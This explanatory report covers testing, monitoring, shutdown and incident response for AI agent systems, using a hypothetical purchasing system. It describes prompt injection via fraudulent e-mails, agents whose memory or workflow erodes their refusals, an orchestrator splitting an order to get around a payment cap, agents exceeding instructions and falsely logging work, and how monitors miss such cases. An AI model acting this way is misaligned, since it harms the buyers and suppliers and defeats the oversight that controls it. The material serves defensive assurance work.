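The joint exercise was the third by an international network of government institutes. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, rather than to rank models, so they did not name the models.

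Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but either exposed the agent to a planted instruction or were easy to carry out unsafely. The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the smaller one 23%. Even the best results were worse than those for the weakest category in the network's previous exercise, which had tested conversation. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different.

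The agent passed 46% of tasks, but not all of its failures were harmful. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't operate a tool, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures. The purchasing company should count harmful, refused and unfinished orders separately, because each needs a different remedy.

Poor ability can also look like safety. The Canadian team found that agents working in Farsi often completed only part of a harmful task because a tool call failed, but completed the whole task in English. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. If the search agent ignores a fraudulent e-mail in Polish because it reads Polish badly, the company should expect to lose that protection with the next model.

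Each combination of model and language had only one run. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so many of the differences between languages may be due to chance. Seah and colleagues therefore give more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures. They also found that some agents noticed they were in a simulation, which can distort results in the ways described earlier for base models.

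The UK-led part on cybersecurity shows how misleading a single run can be. Two other models tried each of 79 hacking tasks ten times. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 of the tasks, and the other did so for 39. On about half the tasks, then, a second attempt might have reversed the result of the first. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

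Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one task referred to the file "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a faulty test machine in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, so the faults may not have caused all these failures.

A broken machine in a hacking test makes a model look less capable than it is, but a fault in a safety test can make a system look safer than it is. For example, a purchasing system whose payment tool has crashed will make no wrong payments. The software firm should therefore confirm that ordinary orders go through in the test environment. It should also plant a few wrong payments in the records to see whether the graders find them.

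### How many clean runs are enough

The 3/*n* limit used in earlier calculations comes from a short derivation. Suppose the system fails on a share *p* of orders, and the tests are independent and typical of real orders. The probability that *n* tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

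Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, at least one failure would appear more than 95% of the time.

| Failure rate to show, with 95% confidence | Clean runs needed | Time to receive as many real orders, at 1,200 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 months |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2½ years |
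| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 25 years |

A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 runs. If the firm repairs the fault, it can't count the earlier clean runs, because they came from a different version of the system.

Repeated attempts can also produce a clean result by luck. A system that fails on 1% of orders has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. If the firm tests ten revised versions that are no better than the original, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The safety case should therefore report every round of testing, including the ones the system failed.

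Graders' mistakes also weaken the result. If they miss a share *m* of failures, *n* runs with no reported failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/(*n*(1 − *m*)). With 300 runs and graders that miss a quarter of failures, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.3%. The loss is modest if the misses are random, but if the graders always miss one kind of failure, no number of runs will reveal it.

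Real use breaks the formula's assumptions in more serious ways.

*Runs are not independent.* In three of NVIDIA's scenarios, no attack succeeded in 105 runs. As with the telecom agent's repeated tasks, the upper limit on the success rate depends on what counts as a separate test. It is about 3% if every run counts, but 13% if only the 21 different attacks do.

The formula treats each test as a random draw from what the system will encounter, but attackers choose what to try. A criminal who finds an attack that still works despite NVIDIA's added instruction will use it again, and the average will then be a poor guide to the company's losses.

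*The environment changes.* The 300 tests described earlier included only five for each combination of part, message and tool state. Five runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45% for that combination. This matters little while the combination is rare, but if a new supplier often sends ambiguous messages, the 1% limit for the whole system no longer holds.

The firm can run fewer tests by concentrating on the orders that could go badly wrong. Suppose one order in 100 attracts a fraudulent e-mail, and only those orders can lead to a payment to a criminal. If 300 varied fraud attempts all fail, fewer than 1 in 100 such attempts succeed, so the system pays a criminal on fewer than 1 in 10,000 orders. That takes 300 tests instead of 30,000. But the firm has to know how common fraud is, and its test frauds must be as convincing as real ones. For the worst failures,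 a limit in code, such as the payment tool's check against finance's list, is still better evidence than a measured rate.

### Who does the testing

A firm that tests its own product has an interest in the result, so a buyer may want an outside tester but be unable to tell which ones are good. Participants in a 2025 pilot asked for an accreditation framework and industry standards on what to test and how, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025). The foundation, a subsidiary of IMDA, now runs an accreditation scheme for AI testers, which EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes as reportedly the first in Asia. On 14 October IMDA announced the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

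The AI Verify Foundation assesses a firm's technical competence, track record, finances and capacity under its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. It charges no fee, and firms must renew their accreditation after 12 months. Accreditation shows that a firm can carry out certain kinds of test competently, but it does not certify that any system the firm has tested is safe.

The scheme's tests cover only an agreed list of risks at one point in time. They exclude emergent risks, differences between deployments, problems in connecting to other companies' systems, and later changes. For the purchasing system, that leaves out much of what could go wrong, including problems caused by a supplier's new sales agent or a replaced base model. The programme's page cites IMDA's earlier kit, which is for applications such as chatbots, as an example of the standard it applies to testers. A buyer should therefore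 ask whether a firm's accreditation covers agents, and which risks it covers.

Even a competent tester can check only the parts of the system it has access to. The software firm may regard its prompts and harness as trade secrets, and it can't give the tester access to the internals of a base model that someone else owns. The table shows what a tester could check at different levels of access.

| The tester can use | It can check | It still can't check |
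|---|---|---|
| The system as a customer would | Final results and their visible effects | How the agents reached them |
| Also the logs of messages and tool calls | Whole trajectories | How the system responds to faults that did not occur |
| Also a test copy with replaceable tools and memory | Whether injected faults spread | Whether a limit is in the code or only in the prompt |
| Also the prompts, permissions and harness code | Whether limits can be bypassed | Why the base model behaves as it does |

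Singapore AISI expects most outside testers to connect through an ordinary programming interface, which may provide only the first level of access. In sensitive sectors, testers may have to work on the operator's premises and under its confidentiality rules. This could also suit the software firm, since testers could read its harness code without taking a copy. Singapore AISI advises testers to collect as little data as possible and anonymise it early, which would protect the suppliers whose quotes appear in the logs.

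Testers can learn something without the source code. Chee reports that ST Engineering will open a centre in 2027 to look for hidden weaknesses in the software of robots, drones and robotaxis, and that it can examine finished software without seeing the code. An agent is harder to examine this way if its model runs on the developer's servers, because the tester doesn't have the complete product.

The buyer has the most influence over access before it signs the contract. It could require the software firm to give a tester chosen by the buyer a test copy and full logs, and to do so again whenever the model, tools or permissions change. It could also insist on seeing the tester's full report, including any access the tester requested but did not get.

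## Keeping the assurance valid while the system runs

A contract can require new tests whenever the software firm changes a model, tool or permission. But even if the firm changes nothing, the purchasing system could behave differently in June than it did in January's tests. Engineers call this gradual departure from the approved system "drift".

### How an approved system drifts

The model can change without a new version number. Many services use a router, a program that picks a model for each request by weighing ability, cost, speed and safety. Lotfi and Karim (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, warn that an attacker can write text that makes a router choose a cheaper model with weaker safety training. A price change could have the same effect without an attacker.

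Tools change too, so a long record of correct behaviour is weak evidence about a tool's next release. Lotfi and Karim describe postmark-mcp, an e-mail tool that behaved correctly for fifteen releases. Then one added line of code began copying every outgoing e-mail to an attacker, and the tool reached hundreds of organisations before it was removed.

Changes to websites can cause drift even when every part of the system works. If a supplier starts showing prices per box instead of per filter, the search agent may still copy the numbers correctly, but the orchestrator will compare prices for different quantities.

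The agents write to memory themselves, so it changes with almost every order. These changes are also the hardest to control by version number, because the system is meant to learn from its work.

### What experience can do to an agent

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how safety changes in agents that improve themselves. In one experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and wrote down the strategies that worked. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without those notes. In another, a program spent 20 rounds rearranging an agent's workflow to make it better at coding. The table gives the results as percentages. The last column shows the effect of adding a simple instruction, such as to treat the notes as references, not rules.

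| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory | Attacks that succeeded | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Attacks that succeeded | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

In both experiments, the underlying models stayed the same and no attacker tampered with the agent. The seemingly harmless new workflow produced three answers and chose one. Its selection step favored detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request tended to be the most harmful. In the memory experiment, the longer prompt, rather than the content of the notes, might explain part of the fall.

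Safety declined gradually in models that trained themselves on tasks they had generated, but suddenly in a customer-service agent with a memory. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of conversation and gave the agent ten test queries after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. One simulated run can't show how common such collapses are, but it shows that a system can pass a scheduled test and become unsafe soon afterwards.

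Agents that make their own tools had similar problems. Across eight models, agents used an insecure tool, or used a sound tool insecurely, in 65.5% of the test cases. When agents adopted tools from the internet, the best model rejected only 7.28% of projects with hidden malicious code. An instruction to check for danger raised this to 69.0%. Today's models would probably do better on all these tests, since the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

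The purchasing system could learn a bad lesson in the same way. Suppose the orchestrator skips the price comparison on one urgent order, the filters arrive early, and the manager gives the order the highest rating. If the orchestrator saves the note "skip comparisons for regular suppliers", it will read that advice before every later order. The software firm could let agents save dated facts with their sources, such as a quoted discount, but require a person to approve any note about how to do the work.

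### When to test again

The company needs a list of changes that trigger new tests, and a way to notice each one.

| Change | How the company notices | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A different model answers, or the router's rules change | The harness logs the model behind each reply | All tests that depend on the model |
| New harness code, prompt or tool | Its fingerprint no longer matches | Complete test orders, including orders with injected faults |
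| New agent or permission | The credential service reports it | The calculation of what the combined permissions allow |
| A supplier changes its website or starts using a sales agent | A buyer compares a few prices with the search agent's results each week | Test orders with that supplier |
| The agents have saved 100 new notes | A counter in the database | Test orders with the current notes loaded |
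| Staff order different parts or larger quantities | A monthly comparison with the mix of test orders | Tests of the orders that have become more common |
| Someone publishes a new attack | Notices from the model developer and security agencies | Injection tests that use the attack |
| An incident or near-miss | The incident log | The tests that should have revealed the problem |

Some changes will not be on this list, so the company could also run 30 test orders every week. Suppose the system normally fails on 1% of them and an unnoticed change raises this to 10%. If the company investigates after any single failure, it has a 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96% chance of noticing the change in the first week, but it will also investigate about one normal week in four. If it waits for two failures in the same week, the chance of noticing in the first week falls to 82%, and false alarms fall to about two a year.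 A rise from 1% to 2% would take much longer to detect under either rule.

### Why permitted actions can break a rule

Runtime checks operate between these tests. The simplest kind compares each action with a rule before allowing the action to run, as the payment tool does with its caps and account list. But a series of actions can break a rule even when each action is allowed on its own.

Suppose the orchestrator may postpone an order by up to two days if it expects a lower price. The workshop has filters for twelve more days and delivery takes five, so the company must order by day 7. The orchestrator postpones the order to day 2, then to days 4, 6 and 8. A check on each action allows all four postponements because each is two days long, but a check on the whole trajectory adds them up and blocks the fourth, which would miss the day 7 deadline.

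Lotfi and Karim give two examples with higher stakes, neither involving an attacker. An agent that allocates capacity on a 5G network gradually gives less priority to the emergency services. Each adjustment passes its check, but the network misses the deadline for restoring their service. A hospital agent speeds up several discharges, each with good reason, but together they break a rule on how long the hospital must observe its patients.

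Unlike a check on one action, a trajectory check has to store totals and dates, keep them from one task to the next, and include every agent that contributes. Lotfi and Karim find that most current checks treat each action separately, and that those that follow a sequence cover only one agent and rely on handwritten rules. They set out a research agenda but do not test a solution.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentArmor*, built and tested a trajectory check for one type of rule, about where information comes from and where it may go. Suppose the search agent reads supplier A's confidential quote and then writes to supplier B. It has permission to do both. Before the e-mail leaves, AgentArmor goes through these steps:

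1. It turns the trajectory into a graph that shows which earlier inputs influenced each action. An AI model works out these connections, for instance that a sentence in the e-mail depends on A's quote.
2. It adds what it knows about each tool, including effects that the trajectory doesn't show, such as files that the tool creates.
3. It labels the data by confidentiality and trustworthiness, and passes the labels along the graph. Anything based partly on confidential data becomes confidential, and anything based partly on untrusted data becomes untrusted.
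4. It blocks the e-mail, because confidential text would reach someone who may not see it.

The same labels would block a payment whose account number came from a stranger's e-mail. They would not catch the postponed order, because they track where information came from, and catching that order requires a running total.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, AgentArmor cut the success rate of prompt injection from 41% to 3%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73% to 72%. Its accuracy depended on the model. With GPT-4o, it caught 93% of the attacks that would have succeeded and wrongly stopped 2% of harmless cases. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it caught 85% of those attacks and wrongly stopped 8% of harmless cases. The benchmark's attacks follow set patterns, so an attacker who aimed to mislead the model in step 1 might succeed more often.

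Even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than real ones. If 12 of the purchasing company's 1,200 orders a year attract an attack that would work, the better version catches about 11 of them and wrongly stops about 24 harmless orders. The weaker version catches about 10 and wrongly stops 95. About nine in ten of the weaker version's alarms are therefore false, and a buyer may stop taking them seriously.

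Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a runtime check with far fewer false alarms. A second AI model, used as a classifier, reviews risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something harmful. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. Together, the two stages blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from ordinary work, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

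In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and prompts a person for input.

### What human approval adds

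People who must approve many actions stop reading the requests closely, so they may not catch what the software misses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. This rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are safe.

A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while an updated version of the classifier caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so adding their decisions to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

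Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. But the artificial setting alone does not easily explain the decline within a session, which suggests that a company should limit how many requests each approver sees. The type of request also matters, since users rejected 39% of Claude's proposed plans but 3% of its requests for single actions. A buyer might likewise give more thought to one weekly purchasing plan than to thirty separate payments.

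Experienced users already supervise agents differently from new users. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic's February 2026 measurements of how people use Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's account, attributes both trends to users moving from approving each step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, says that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

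The measurements show what users do but don't establish whether they step in at the right moments. Interruptions would also rise if experienced users gave their agents harder tasks. Stepping in works only if the user can still reverse the action.

Approvers may also adopt the agent's opinion without noticing. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts each worked with an agent that favoured one of several defensible choices, selected at random. The analysts went along with the agent's choice 86% of the time. If the payments agent recommends approval, the buyer's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the payment is right. The buyer could look at the order and invoice before seeing the recommendation.

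The company can test how well its approvers catch errors by planting a few wrong invoices among the real ones and setting the payment tool to reject the planted ones even if they are approved. A buyer who catches only two out of ten is a weaker safeguard than the safety case assumes.

### Stopping in steps

Shutting everything down when a check or a person finds a problem may itself cause harm, such as leaving the workshop without parts. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a series of responses that become stronger as the danger increases. The examples for the purchasing system are invented.

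| Response | Possible trigger | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down or limit one tool | The search agent requests the same page 200 times | All other work |
| Pause the agent | The orchestrator keeps trying to exceed its permit | The other agents finish tasks that don't depend on it |
| Cut the agent off from sensitive resources | The search agent tries to send out a confidential quote | It can search public pages without access to the mailbox |
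| Shut down permanently | An agent tries to change its own permissions or logs | Staff order by hand |

Separate monitors, which Khan and colleagues call guardian agents, watch for problems so that the system doesn't depend on an agent's reports about itself. The framework also quarantines suspect tools, data and outputs, and can restrict an agent to reading or searching until someone finds the cause.

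In AGENTSAFE, Khan and colleagues want operators to set measurable targets for stopping an agent. In their example, a hospital system must halt an unauthorised request for patient records within 200 milliseconds, at least 99.9% of the time. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that reliability would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. The tests should also cover conditions that make stopping harder, such as when the agent has just started a subagent or the network is slow. AGENTSAFE is still a proposal with a test plan, so nobody yet knows how well its steps work together.

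### Undoing what the agent has done

Stopping an agent prevents further actions but doesn't undo those it has already completed. AGENTSAFE's recovery stage has no step for undoing them, so the company needs its own procedure for this.

Suppose a criminal uses a supplier's mailbox to offer filters at a third below the usual price. By the time a monitor pauses the orchestrator, the system has taken four actions.

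| Completed action | How to undo it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the order with the usual supplier | Place it again | Before that supplier sells out |
| Placed an order at the false price | Cancel it | The supplier's limit, perhaps 24 hours |
| Told the manager that the filters would arrive on Friday | Send a correction | Before the manager schedules repairs |
| Saved the false price as a note | Delete it, along with any notes based on it | Before the next order |

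Database engineers call such reversals compensating transactions and usually run them in reverse order. Here the deadlines matter more than the order. Before each action runs, the harness can record how to reverse it and by when. An action with no such record needs to be approved or blocked before it runs.

The agent that made the mistake should not undo it, because its context still contains the false e-mail. Ordinary code can cancel the order, and a buyer can handle the rest. Someone also has to find every other order that the false note influenced. Restoring last week's copy of the database would remove the note but not those orders, and would also delete good notes.

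### Logs that can serve as evidence

Investigators can find those orders only if the logs show which notes were in an agent's context at each step. The logs should also record which model answered, the tool's own reply, the permit, and the screen on which a buyer approved the action. According to Lotfi and Karim, current monitoring frameworks leave out routing decisions, so an investigator might not learn that a weaker model had handled the order.

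Khan and colleagues propose digitally signing every tool call and decision and storing them in an append-only log. One common design also stores in each entry a fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone later alters an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Matching fingerprints show that nobody has changed the record, but not that it was true when the system wrote it. For example, an agent could log that it compared five prices when it didn't. If the network gateway also logged five page requests, that is good evidence that the agent at least fetched the pages.

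Lotfi and Karim think agents could become easier to audit than the human processes they replace, since software can record each step in a standard form. They acknowledge that these records take up storage and can compromise privacy. The purchasing company could keep confidential quotes in a separate store and put only their fingerprints in the log, so an auditor can confirm which quote the agent read without seeing the price.

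### The US guidance on incidents

In October 2026, after that summer's test incidents, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It calls agents "SI agents", short for super intelligence, but its definition covers any generative model with software that lets it choose and take actions. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. ISSSource's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) notes that the guidance emphasises models that are unreleased or have reduced safeguards. The agencies add that the practices may also apply to deployers.

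A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

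Suppose the orchestrator splits the €900 order from the earlier example to avoid the €500 cap. If both orders go through, that is probably a control incident, even if the company needed the parts. If the payment tool adds up the two orders and refuses the second, it is a near-miss. If the orchestrator split the order because a supplier's e-mail contained a hidden instruction to do so, the agencies would not treat it as primarily a control incident, because an attacker directed it. The company may need days to find out which of these happened, so its first response should be the same in every case.

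The table lists the ten practices, with an example of how the purchasing company might apply each.

| Stage | Practice | Purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Assume that agents will find and use any wrong setting |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Rehearse a shutdown, and agree how to score severity |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Watch for split orders and repeated refusals |
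| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Plant test errors, and keep agents from editing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Save contexts and notes before restarting anything |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Contain the agent, then work through the list of actions to undo |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Repeat the failed case on a test copy |
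| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Tell a supplier that its quote has leaked |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Know in advance which authority to contact |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish the cause without suppliers' confidential data |

CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes the document as the US government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes that developers use for model tests. The guidance recommends that organisations coordinate with affected parties and open a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But it is voluntary, which supports Parnes's criticism on behalf of victims. A supplier whose quote has leaked can't use it to force the purchasing company to disclose the leak, and a reporting channel is of little use to someone who doesn't know that an agent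 was involved. The company could promise in its supplier contracts to give notice within a fixed time, which would turn practice 8 into a duty that suppliers can enforce.

### From an incident back to the safety case

An investigation should identify both the faulty component and the claim or assumption in the safety case that failed. Suppose the payment tool stopped the split order. The claim about the daily total still holds, but the safety case never listed an agent getting around a cap as a hazard. The software firm should add that hazard, then search old logs for other pairs of orders to the same supplier, much as Anthropic and the UK institute searched their old transcripts.

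The firm should also add the case to its tests, as Khan and colleagues recommend for every incident. The tests need to include variations of the case, because a repair might stop two orders on the same day but miss two orders placed on consecutive days or through different suppliers. The payment tool may need a weekly total as well as a daily one.

Near-misses can reveal a false sub-claim before any money is lost. One sub-claim in the safety case is that the model misreads supplier text, or obeys a hidden instruction, on fewer than 1% of orders. If the payment tool blocks 20 payments in 400 orders because the agents misread an invoice, that sub-claim is almost certainly false. The safety case then depends on the payment tool alone. The owners of the case should either repair the earlier safeguard or stop claiming it.

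Actual orders can also test the top claim's 2% limit on wrong payments. If the company finds three wrong payments in its first 400 orders, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.9%. A fourth would raise that upper limit to about 2.3%. Those orders would then no longer support the claim, though they would not prove it false. The company could therefore decide in advance that buyers will go back to approving every order after a fourth wrong payment. The count includes only the errors that someone finds, so a buyer should also check a random sample of payments that raised no alarm.
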